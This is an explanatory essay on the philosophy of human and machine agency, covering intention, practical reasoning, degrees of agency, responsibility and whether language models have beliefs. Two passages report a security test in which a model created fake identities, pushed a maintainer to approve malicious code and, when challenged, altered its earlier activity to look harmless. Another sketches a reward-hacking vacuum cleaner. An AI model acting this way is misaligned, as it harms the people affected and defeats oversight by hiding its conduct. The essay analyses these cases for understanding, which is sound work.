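# Human and machine agency: action, intention, practical reasoning and responsibility

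## What it means to act, to intend and to be responsible

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what that capacity is, mostly with human beings in mind. The answers matter outside philosophy because people praise, blame, sue and punish one another far more for what they do than for what merely happens to them. Machines now clean floors and drive through cities, and programs built on large language models (networks that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) write software and send email with little supervision. Do these machines act in the same sense as a person, and who should be held responsible when they do harm?

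The word "agent" causes confusion because software engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers apply it to any program that uses tools to pursue a task with some independence. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review written for engineers, cautions that agency "means something rather different in philosophy", where the term brings in intentions and mental causes. In a thin sense that covers both uses, an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings based on how it represents them. Claims that an agent has anything more, such as intention, deliberation or freedom, need separate arguments.

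### One broken vase

Suppose a vase stands on a low table by a window. The wind could tip it over, a robot vacuum cleaner could drive into the table leg and make it fall, or a person could break it. The pieces on the floor would look the same in each case.

In a very loose sense, the wind, the machine and the person all act on the vase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, because it requires only a cause and an effect. The wind is clearly a happening, because air flows from high pressure to low and its path doesn't depend on a task. The vacuum cleaner, however, has a task, and if a chair is in its way, it goes around the chair and continues cleaning the floor.

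An old test of agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace to Aristotle, is whether a thing's movement has its source in the thing itself. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, but so does a clockwork mouse. A better test is whether a task best explains the movement. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) compares the robot with a particle of dust that draughts blow around the same room. The two might trace the same path, but only the robot's path is best explained by a task. This kind of movement can be called goal-directed behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a separate level between involuntary movement and intentional action, with a spider as the example.

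A person can break a vase in several ways. If somebody shoves her into the table and her body knocks the vase down, that is a happening, not an action of hers. If she throws the vase at the wall during an argument, that is an intentional action. An intermediate case is that she reaches for the light switch in the dark and her elbow knocks the vase over. Philosophers handle this case by noting that one event can have many descriptions. In the stock example, a person turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The event is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar", but the person still did both. In the same way, the woman reaching for the switch broke the vase unintentionally. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, and being shoved into a table is not intentional on her part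 under any description.

The vacuum cleaner did not break the vase intentionally, but its movement may have been intentional under some other description, such as "cleaning the floor". If it was, the machine broke the vase as the woman did with her elbow, by accident while doing something else. If it was not, its collision with the table was a happening like the gust of wind, only with a more complicated cause. The two leading accounts of agency disagree about whether the movement was intentional under any description.

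### Acting for a reason

According to the standard account of agency, an agent acts when its own mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause and explain its behavior. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, or the aim with which one does it.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), started from the question "Why?". The woman who threw the vase can say she did it to hurt him, or because she could not stand the sight of it, and either answer gives a reason for acting. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the idea by saying that intentional actions are those to which this sense of "Why?" applies. The woman at the light switch will say "I didn't know it was there", which means the question does not apply. After the shove, she can say "he pushed me", which explains the fall by giving a cause rather than a reason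 for acting. Anscombe did not think of the reason as an inner event that sets the body moving.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action has two parts: a desire or other favourable attitude towards some result, and a belief that the action will help bring it about. Suppose a woman throws her mother-in-law's vase because she wants to hurt her husband and believes that smashing it will do so. Her desire and belief fit the pattern of Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which one premise gives the goal and the other a way of reaching it. Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the action, because otherwise we couldn't distinguish the reason a person acted on from a reason she merely had. If the woman had also just seen a wasp on the vase's rim and wanted to get rid of it, either motive would make sense of the throw. On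 Davidson's account, she acted on the one that caused her to throw it.

The causal claim has a well-known weakness. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and he believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet letting go was something that happened to him, not something he did. The mental states therefore have to cause the movement *in the right way*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty of spelling that out is the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. Philosophers have repaired other parts of the theory, and many now treat intention as a state in its own right, partly because of Michael Bratman's work on plans. Although the climber problem remains unsolved, the encyclopedia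 describes the causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

### Agency as what a system can do

The functional account instead defines agency by what a system can do (represent its surroundings, pursue goals, plan, learn), whatever the system is made of. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) borrows Philip Pettit's example of a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts any it finds into a bucket. Nyholm counts this as agency of the most basic sort, "pursuing goals on the basis of representations, within certain limited domains". Chai and Railton likewise see little reason to deny the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent", as long as we keep its limits in mind.

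Nyholm does not object to Anscombe and Davidson in general, but he thinks that with robots it is better to find out first which functions the machine performs. This is a reasonable procedure, because we can test what a car does when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, while philosophers of mind have no agreed test for whether the car has a desire.

The case for the standard account is strong because it explains why the throw and the shove differ even when the vase lands in the same place, and it ties action to reasons, which people ask about when they consider blaming someone. Critics find it too demanding because many creatures seem to act without beliefs and desires of the required kind. Davidson held that such attitudes require language, which excluded dogs, babies and, when he was writing, every machine, but it is less clear that this requirement excludes a program that converses fluently.

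The functional account easily counts dogs and babies as agents. The worry is that too many things then qualify, and that calling a vacuum cleaner an agent leaves open whether it had a reason for anything. A functionalist can accept this and say that blame requires richer capacities than agency does.

The standard account does not by itself rule out agency in machines. Most of its defenders are realists about the mind, who hold that a system has a belief only if it has an inner state that represents the world as being a certain way. It is far from obvious that artificial systems have such states. Daniel Dennett held instead that we can properly ascribe beliefs and desires to a system if we can predict its behavior well by assuming it acts rationally on them. He called this approach the intentional stance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on Dennett's view, there is no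 obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines. Two people who accept the standard account can therefore disagree about whether an automated car acts intentionally, because they disagree about what a belief is.

Nyholm argues that a machine's unpredictability is not enough to free its owner from responsibility for the harm it causes. If equipment runs on a randomising procedure, and its user knows that it is dangerous and beyond control, the user can sensibly be held responsible for what it does. He concludes that a machine must be an autonomous agent in some non-trivial sense before it can put human responsibility in doubt. So those who deny that machines are agents will look to the people around them when assigning responsibility. Anyone who grants machines agency has to say how much they have, and whether it reduces the responsibility of those people.

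### Three things "responsible" can mean

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that the car's sensors had not detected, and the man riding in it died. The crash raises at least three different questions about responsibility.

Something is causally responsible for the crash if it helped to bring it about, as the sensor failure and the truck's position did. Someone is morally responsible for what they did if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The sensor helped to cause the crash but is not a fitting target of blame, whereas an engineer who knew that it failed in bright light and kept quiet could be. Philosophers dispute the exact conditions for moral responsibility, though most accounts involve some mix of knowledge and control. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame, as when the law makes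 a manufacturer pay for a defect that no reasonable test would have found.

Tesla said publicly that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised to make its sensors better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm reads the two together as admitting, in a way, that the product may have been part of the cause, while denying legal and perhaps also moral responsibility.

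The distinction also clarifies the term "responsibility gap", which means a case where a machine causes harm that someone should answer for, but nobody is a fitting target of blame. The gap is in moral responsibility, so it can remain even after an insurer has fully compensated the family of someone the machine killed.

### Two things "autonomous" can mean

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without moment-to-moment human control. This operational autonomy comes in degrees, and a vacuum cleaner that runs while its owner is at work has a fair amount. Operational autonomy is separate from the power to decide. Cheong and colleagues quote a philosophical paper's point that a system can be technically autonomous and still "merely advisory in decisional terms". For example, a program might read scans overnight and leave its recommendations for a doctor.

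Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government, which is acting on goals or principles that are one's own. Harry Frankfurt thought this separates persons from other agents, because a person has desires and also cares which of them lead to action. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. A robot vacuum cleaner can run unattended for a long time, but it doesn't care what moves it to act.

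Each kind of autonomy can occur without the other. A patient who chooses a gruelling treatment and then follows the nurses' instructions governs herself but has almost no operational autonomy. Current machines tend to have operational autonomy but little self-government. Chai and Railton note that, for now, people mostly set the machine's goals, as when a passenger names a destination or an engineer specifies a task, and the machine is free to choose the sub-goals and the plan.

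### How the machines get to their next move

Four cases cover most of the ground: a robot vacuum cleaner, an automated car, a language-model agent and an adult human being.

The vacuum cleaner runs on fixed rules and a map. At first it wanders about while its sensors record where the floor is open and where something blocks the way. Then it goes to any floor on the map that it has not covered. If the bumper registers contact, it backs up, turns, and marks the spot. If the battery is low, it returns to the dock. The rules treat a vase only as an obstacle. If the table leg is too thin for the sensors to detect, the machine applies the rule for open floor and drives on.

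An automated car uses cameras and other sensors to build a model of the scene, with a position and speed for each object. The software predicts where those objects will be over the next few seconds, generates several paths the car could take, and scores each one for collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and progress towards the destination. The car follows the best-scoring path for a fraction of a second, then repeats the cycle. Some makers train a single network to do several of these stages. Either way, the scores can only be as good as the sensing, so if the system doesn't detect a truck, it adds no collision risk to the score of a path that runs into it.

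A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out through software tools or a robot body, and reads the result. Say the owner of the broken vase asks one to order a replacement. The program gives the model the request, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far, all as text. The model responds with text naming a step, such as a search for the maker's name. The program runs the search and adds the results to the record, which the model reads before choosing the next step. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit. Nobody writes the steps in advance, and they can surprise people. Fourie recounts a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, then unreleased, created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve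 malicious code.

The adult human is the standard for judging the other three, though adults don't always act deliberately. They weigh reasons, make plans and change their minds, but they also drive home on habit and could not say afterwards why they changed lanes where they did. A fair comparison has to include both kinds of human conduct.

Systems can learn some of this behaviour instead of having designers write it all by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time by trying actions, receiving scores, and adjusting so that higher-scoring choices become more likely. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function, and it defines success for the learner. If a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for each gram of dust it picks up, with no deduction for breakages, smashing a vase does not lower its score, and it can score very well by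 tipping its dust back out and collecting it again. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it improved as they took human input away, though people still supplied the rules and the definition of a win. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, which suits programming and mathematics especially well because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains, a computer can check the answers.

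Agents in late 2026 show that pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's report of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found no model-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2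 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

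## Kinds and degrees of agency

If agency depends on what a system can do, agents can differ a great deal. Many writers on machines therefore ask how much agency a thing has, and in which respects, as well as whether it has any. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, points out that we learn little from a yes-or-no answer. A theory that counts only humans as agents, or counts all animals and AI systems, cannot explain how a chess program differs from a cat.

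Biology also gives reason to think that agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton describe a sponge larva that has only the forerunner of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a coral reef to anchor itself. Agency evolved from parts that were not agents, and the larva suggests that this happened gradually.

### From sorting objects to answering criticism

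Pettit's object-sorting robot has about as little agency as a thing can have. When it finds nothing of the right shape, it keeps moving around the room until something turns up. For all the example tells us, it could do nothing useful anywhere else. Nyholm starts from this robot and defines four kinds of agency, each within a limited domain such as traffic or a sport:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing goals on the basis of representations.
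- *Principled agency* is pursuing goals on the basis of representations while rules or principles regulate and constrain the pursuit.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over control.
- *Responsible agency* is pursuing goals in the light of representations and within rules, plus two abilities: to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend or change it on the basis of one's principles or of principled criticism.

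In football, a player who only tries to get the ball into the net shows basic agency. If she also stays onside and keeps her hands off the ball, her agency is principled. It becomes supervised when a referee enforces these rules. She shows responsible agency when she can argue that her tackle was fair, or accept that it was not and tackle differently next time.

Supervised agency is an odd member of this series because it describes the agent's position among other agents and adds no new skill. Having a referee does not make a player more capable. Responsible agency is also social, but it treats people more as equals, since those who owe each other justifications cannot simply give each other orders. Nyholm accepts that the series could be extended. A Kantian, for example, would want to add agents who act on principles they have chosen because everyone could adopt them.

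By these definitions, an automated car has much more advanced agency than Pettit's robot. It uses a model of its surroundings to reach a destination while following traffic rules. It also has supervisors, either the person in the driving seat or the engineers who monitor the cars and update their software. Nyholm argues that it lacks responsible agency because it "cannot enter into a discussion" of the reasons for and against what it does.

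Nyholm compares the car with a small child. The child crosses a room to get to her toys and follows her parents' rules while they watch, but she probably can't yet argue the merits of what she did. She and the car therefore show the same kinds of agency, although hers has a much wider range. Unlike the car, she also starts some activities herself, such as playing with her toys because she wants to. When a parent tells her to rake the leaves and supervises her, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if she does most of the raking. All of the car's trips are like the raking, because a passenger picks the destination and designers and lawmakers set the rules. Nyholm uses this to argue that people remain responsible for what the car does.

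### Machines that can explain themselves

Nyholm published this in 2017, when cars could not hold a sensible conversation. Today a manufacturer could connect a language model to a car's driving records, and if a passenger asked why the car braked, the model would mention the cyclist on the left. Language-model agents already discuss their own work. Suppose the owner of the broken vase hates online auctions and complains that her agent bought the replacement at one. The agent can explain that the auction was cheaper, and cancel the order. It can also defend the purchase by pointing out that no shop has that glaze in stock. The agent therefore seems to meet Nyholm's definition of responsible agency, at least within shopping.

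The car is a weaker case than the shopping agent. Nyholm's definition requires an agent that can alter its actions in response to criticism, so talking to the car must be able to change how it drives. If one program drives and another talks, the passenger's criticism reaches only the program that talks. That program may explain the braking accurately, but the car will keep braking the same way.

It is also unclear how long a correction to a language-model agent lasts. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Similarly, an agent may follow a correction only while the correction is in its record. It looks like engineers can solve this problem, since they already give agents lasting notes, and Chai and Railton mention methods that let a model adapt during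 use.

The security test with Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a harder case. Fourie reports that when someone challenged the model over what it was doing, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That is a response to criticism, though not the kind Nyholm had in mind. But it doesn't clearly count against responsible agency, because people also hide what they have done, and we usually take that as a sign that they understood the criticism.

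Nyholm denied machines responsible agency because they could not discuss their reasons, but this is no longer true of machines in general. The ability to discuss reasons was a good test when only creatures that had reasons could do it. Now we have to ask whether the reasons a machine gives are the ones that produced its behaviour, and philosophers still dispute whether machines have beliefs of their own at all.

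### What belongs on the list

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser extent, rather than ranking agents on a single scale. The agent shopping for a vase illustrates all seven. *Representation* is detecting and representing features of the surroundings, one's own state and the available moves, which here means the listings, the remaining budget and the tools. *Goal-directedness* is having goals and putting resources into reaching them. *Expectation* combines these two capacities by giving each available move an expected value, so the agent expects more from the maker's own website than from a supermarket's, which is less likely to have the vase. *Decision-making* is using these expected values to select and start a move. *Planning and self-monitoring* is carrying out a sequence of moves over time, such as finding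 the vase, checking its size and paying for it. *Learning* is noticing that a result differs from what one expected (the maker has stopped producing the vase) and revising one's expectations. *Autonomy* is doing all this more or less without outside control.

The capacities depend on one another. Learning, in this sense, requires expectation, because a system that expects nothing can't detect that things turned out differently than expected. A light switch with a motion sensor only starts a fixed response to a stimulus, and few people would think it has much agency.

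Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use only three criteria for agency. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features we choose to describe. For example, a program that gets better at noughts and crosses with practice is adaptable if we describe only its play, because the rules it plays by change, but not if we also describe its learning procedure, because that procedure stays the same.

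Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency do not include goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) criticises this omission and adds that people typically design artificial systems to meet specific objectives. Without a requirement for goals, a robot that reacted to bumps, wandered about unprompted and rewrote its own rules at random would count as an agent. The criteria also omit planning. But Floridi and Sanders wanted a concept of agent that covers things that do good or harm without having mental states or free will, which gave them a reason to keep the list short.

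Dung makes a minimal degree of goal-directedness a precondition for agency. He argues that if a robot selected its movements entirely at random, its independence would serve no purpose. He adds four other dimensions to goal-directedness. Autonomy is the ability to start acting on one's own and, at higher levels, to rely more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, which requires having learned that some results are valuable because of what they lead to. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

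One account, which follows Dennett's intentional stance, sets a low bar for having a goal. Ascribing the goal must help us predict, understand or control the system. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, whereas a chess program passes. At a higher level, a system works out the value of an action from what the action will lead to and how good that result would be. A system that acts from habit has learned only that the action tends to go well. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals with an outcome devaluation experiment. They train a rat to press a lever for food, put the rat off that food, and then see whether it goes on pressing. A rat that presses as eagerly as before is acting from habit.

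Dung has no separate dimension for learning, which he includes under autonomy and planning. Chai and Railton's seven capacities do not include acting for reasons, and they have no separate entry for efficacy, though an agent that can only give advice differs a good deal from one that can spend money. They say that more sophisticated agents also have self-reflection, emotion, memory of particular episodes, an understanding of other minds and the ability to regulate themselves by norms. None of these lists includes breadth, the number of different kinds of task an agent can handle.

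### Four systems side by side

The table rates a robot vacuum cleaner, a driverless car, a language-model agent of late 2026 and an adult human on each of Chai and Railton's capacities. The ratings are rough and matter less than the reasons for them.

| Capacity | Vacuum cleaner | Automated car | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: its map shows where obstacles are, but not what they are | High in traffic: it tracks the position and speed of each object it detects | Broad but second-hand: it depends largely on text and images that others supply | Broad and first-hand: people perceive the world and their own bodies directly |
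| Goal-directedness | Low: it has one main task, which its makers chose | Medium: a passenger sets the destination, and the car balances safety, speed and comfort | High for sub-goals: it can take on most tasks that a user can describe | High: people also form, revise and abandon their ultimate goals |
| Expectation | Very low: its rules lead straight from sensor readings to moves | High in traffic: it predicts what others will do and scores each path | Medium to high: it can work through the likely results of a step, but may skip this | High but fallible: people imagine results, including how others will feel |
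| Decision-making | Low: fixed rules pick the next move | High in traffic: it picks the best-scoring path again and again | High: it chooses each step from an open-ended range | High: people can weigh reasons, though they often act from habit |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Low: it heads for uncovered floor and checks its battery | Medium: it plans a route and the next few seconds of driving | High on software with checkable results, lower on work that needs judgement | High: people plan over decades and notice when they drift |
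| Learning | Low: it updates its map and little else | Low during a trip: its makers do most of the retraining between trips | High in training, lower on the job: new information goes into its record, while the model usually stays the same | High: any experience can change how a person acts later |
| Autonomy | High for one small job: it can clean an empty house | High where it has permission to drive: it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases | Medium to high: it can work for a long time on one instruction, but usually waits for that instruction | High: people start things without anyone asking |

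Some of these entries are debatable, especially the one for expectation in the language-model agent. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton called language models' ability to reason about "what if" questions relatively shallow. An agent could hardly finish a software task that takes a person a working week, though, if it were very bad at anticipating what its changes would do. The entry for learning could also change soon, if developers routinely let models keep learning after release.

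The table doesn't show whether the car or the language-model agent has more agency overall, and there may be no answer. Dung proposes a strict rule for such comparisons: one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither has more agency overall.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and calls the result an "agentic profile". A Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2, in that order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools to use. The car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so by Dung's rule neither has more agency than the other. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without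 tools, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, which puts it below Claude. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3, 1, 2 and 1. It ranks below the car and Claude, but it can't be ranked against the chatbot because it scores higher on autonomy and lower on the other three dimensions.

The efficacy score combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A program with slight influence over the physical world gets the same score, 3, as one with complete control of a simulation. This equivalence is debatable, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer it only as initial guidance. They also point out that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A financial program that recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that carries them out, even if the same model runs both.

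Their scores for language models describe systems that are now old. They suggest measuring goal complexity partly by the length of the tasks a system can complete, compared with the time people need. By that measure, agents have improved enormously since Claude 3.5.

The scores also depend on how each writer defines autonomy and efficacy. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone types a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 2 out of 5, because it composes its answers without help. They also credit it with some efficacy, since its answers influence the people who read them. Dung says that a language model without additional tools has none. All three agree about what ChatGPT does, so a reader told that a system is "highly autonomous" needs to know which scale the writer is using.

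A deeper worry about profiles is that some differences in agency may be differences in kind. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to separate mere dispositions from abilities. A vase is fragile because of what it is made of, and it did nothing to become so. A person who can play the piano had to practise by making poor attempts, hearing the result and adjusting. They argue that machines running on rules of logic have only dispositions like the vase's, while systems that learn by reinforcement can have something closer to abilities, though of a distinct, blended type. If they are right, learning matters more than the other rows of the table, because it separates machines with skills from those that merely behave in complicated ways. A vacuum cleaner that does little more than update a map would then have something closer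 to a disposition than an ability.

Even so, a pianist who stops practising gets worse, whereas a trained model left unused on a disk for ten years will work just as well when someone runs it. Some philosophers think this kind of difference between living things and machines is decisive.

### Must an agent keep itself going?

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set conditions for agency that would exclude most or all of today's machines. They are enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. They begin with a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. Then they ask what must be true for the description to fit.

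An agent must first be a system distinct from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer count as a "workplace" only because the grouping is useful to us. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots are in a similar position. A robot's parts hold together mechanically and do a job its designers value, but it is a single thing only because people treat it as one. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, and the explanation would never end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and repairs its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own individuality.

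An agent must also be the active source of its interactions with the world, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. The agent need not supply the energy for the interaction. The wind carries a gliding bird, which moves its wings only slightly, but the bird is flying to a target and controls how the wind affects it, unlike a vase that the wind knocks off a table.

The remaining condition, normativity, requires the agent to regulate its activity by norms, which on the enactive view must be its own. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate this with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to keep existing, so no designer has to decide this.

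The account allows for actions that aren't aimed at staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself through use, which gives her an identity to preserve beyond her body's survival. A philosopher, for example, struggles to get a sentence right because she sees herself as a philosopher. An action must still come from the agent herself. When a nurse looks after a patient in hospital, the care serves the patient's needs but is not the patient's action.

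Barandiaran and Almendros then apply the conditions to language models. They find no individuality, since people build the models and keep them running, and it isn't clear whether "the system" is the text, the mathematical operations or the hardware. They also find that the models have no norms of their own. Training pushes a model towards targets that engineers chose, and nothing is at stake for the model if it misses them. Their answer on interactional asymmetry is less firm. A plain chatbot only reacts to prompts, but a model whose output feeds back into its next step partly shapes what it will respond to. They accept that agent software strengthens this effect, but still conclude that language models are not agents, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

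They also remarked that language-model agents scored far below people on tests of practical tasks. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because an agent could program for a week without a mistake and still fail to maintain itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that functionalists can count language models as agents without difficulty. A functionalist can also dispute the premises, beginning with the regress. Dung holds that goals consist of real patterns in behaviour, which the intentional stance only helps us to notice. Treating a vacuum cleaner and its map as one system helps us predict a good deal, but adding a nearby lamp to that system doesn't help us predict anything more. If that is a fact about the vacuum cleaner, no observer has to make it true, so the regress doesn't start.

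Dung also argues that agency should not depend on origin or material. Otherwise a machine that worked and behaved exactly like a human being would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. This is a good argument against the view that only flesh can act, but Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that the organisation they require is not restricted to living organisms. To answer them, the functionalist has to explain why self-maintenance should be optional. One reply is that people who knowingly act against their own survival, such as hunger strikers, are still agents. The enactivist can answer that a hunger striker is preserving another sort of identity. But if norms can come from an identity built out of habits, it is less obvious why training could never give a machine norms of its own.

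The dispute is partly about what we want the concept of agency for. Dung openly assumes that artificial agents are possible, because a definition that excluded them could not help us compare machines. An engineer who needs to predict what a car will do has good reason to follow him. The enactive account is better suited to asking whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, which a high score for planning doesn't show.

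A warehouse robot that breaks off its patrol to recharge when its battery is low meets some criteria for agency better than others. It does well on interactional asymmetry because it controls when and where it takes in energy. Its norms are partly its own because, although an engineer may have chosen to send it to the socket at 15 per cent, an empty battery would stop it regardless of what the engineer thought. It does badly on individuality because charging the battery doesn't build or repair its body. A bacterium that stops feeding itself eventually falls apart, whereas a robot that runs out of power stays intact, and anyone with a cable can start it again.

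The charging robot would therefore probably fail the enactive test, and so would a language-model agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing. A robot that replaced its own worn parts, and whose skills faded without use, would come much closer to passing. Barandiaran and colleagues would have no reason to exclude it merely because it was made of metal.

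## Whether machines have intentions

A language-model agent that has ordered a replacement vase seems to have intended to buy one. The agent may really have had that intention, or describing it this way may only help people keep track of a complicated program, as when a driver says the car doesn't want to start. Even if the agent has aims, it may not be committed to them as a person is when she has promised to find a vase by Friday. These are separate questions, because "intention" covers both the aim with which someone acts and the state of being settled on doing something.

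### Predicting a machine from its beliefs and desires

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) compares Dennett's intentional stance with two other ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we would work out a robot vacuum cleaner's next move from its voltages and the friction on its wheels. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers planned, so we expect it to return to the dock when its battery runs low. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and predict that it will act rationally on them. A person playing against a chess program has to take the intentional stance, because she can't follow the circuits and can't predict whether it will trade its knight for her bishop just from knowing that its makers built it to win.

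Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He added that we should take the stance only if it gives us predictions we could not feasibly get otherwise, and that we should not ascribe more detailed beliefs than those predictions need. A thermostat responds in the same way whether it is connected to a room or a fish tank, so at most we should ascribe to it the belief that "the something is too something".

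Davidson held a similar view, and philosophers call such views interpretationism. On these views, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a good explanation is accurate, covers a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and yields predictions that are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because nobody can say in advance when an apple will want to fall. "She wants a coffee" is a much better explanation because it predicts that she will go to the café, that she won't want a fifth cup, and that she may want another tomorrow.

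Interpretationists think a thing has beliefs only if attributing them helps us predict what it does, so somebody's saying that it has beliefs isn't enough. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, might fool a person for an hour. But we can predict its blunders better by treating it as a table of stock replies, so on this view it has no beliefs.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that having a belief requires an inner representation that plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, if we can predict a machine's behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, that is evidence that it has them, but it isn't what having them consists in. We may have to look inside the machine to find out whether it has beliefs.

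John Searle doubted that looking inside a computer would be enough to show that it has intentions. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and beliefs and desires have it as well as intentions. A shopping list is about eggs only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A shopper's thought that she has run out of eggs is about eggs whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is original, or "intrinsic". Searle imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to match Chinese characters until his written answers passed for a native speaker's. He would still not understand Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program would not understand it either.

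Dennett replied that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection gave our brains the functions that make their states represent food or danger. If he is right, having a designer doesn't disqualify a machine from having intentions.

### Evidence from inside language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

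Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board, yet it learned to produce legal moves with high probability. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

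The probe's low error rate doesn't prove that the model uses a picture of the board, because the probe might have worked out the position from traces of the moves. So the researchers edited the model's internal activity as though a square had changed, and its predictions shifted to match the altered board. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model handled those games just as well, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised games.

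The evidence on rhyme bears more directly on intention. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, composes poetry found that features for possible rhyming words become active before the model writes the line leading up to them. A representation of the last word therefore helps to produce the earlier ones, which is roughly what an aim does in a person. This is a plan, although it covers only one line of verse.

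The condition about selection is fairly easy to meet, because training keeps the internal settings that reduce a model's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. Training has no counterpart to random mutation, since each adjustment is already directed at reducing errors. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason for this difference to matter, because both processes give a state something it is supposed to do.

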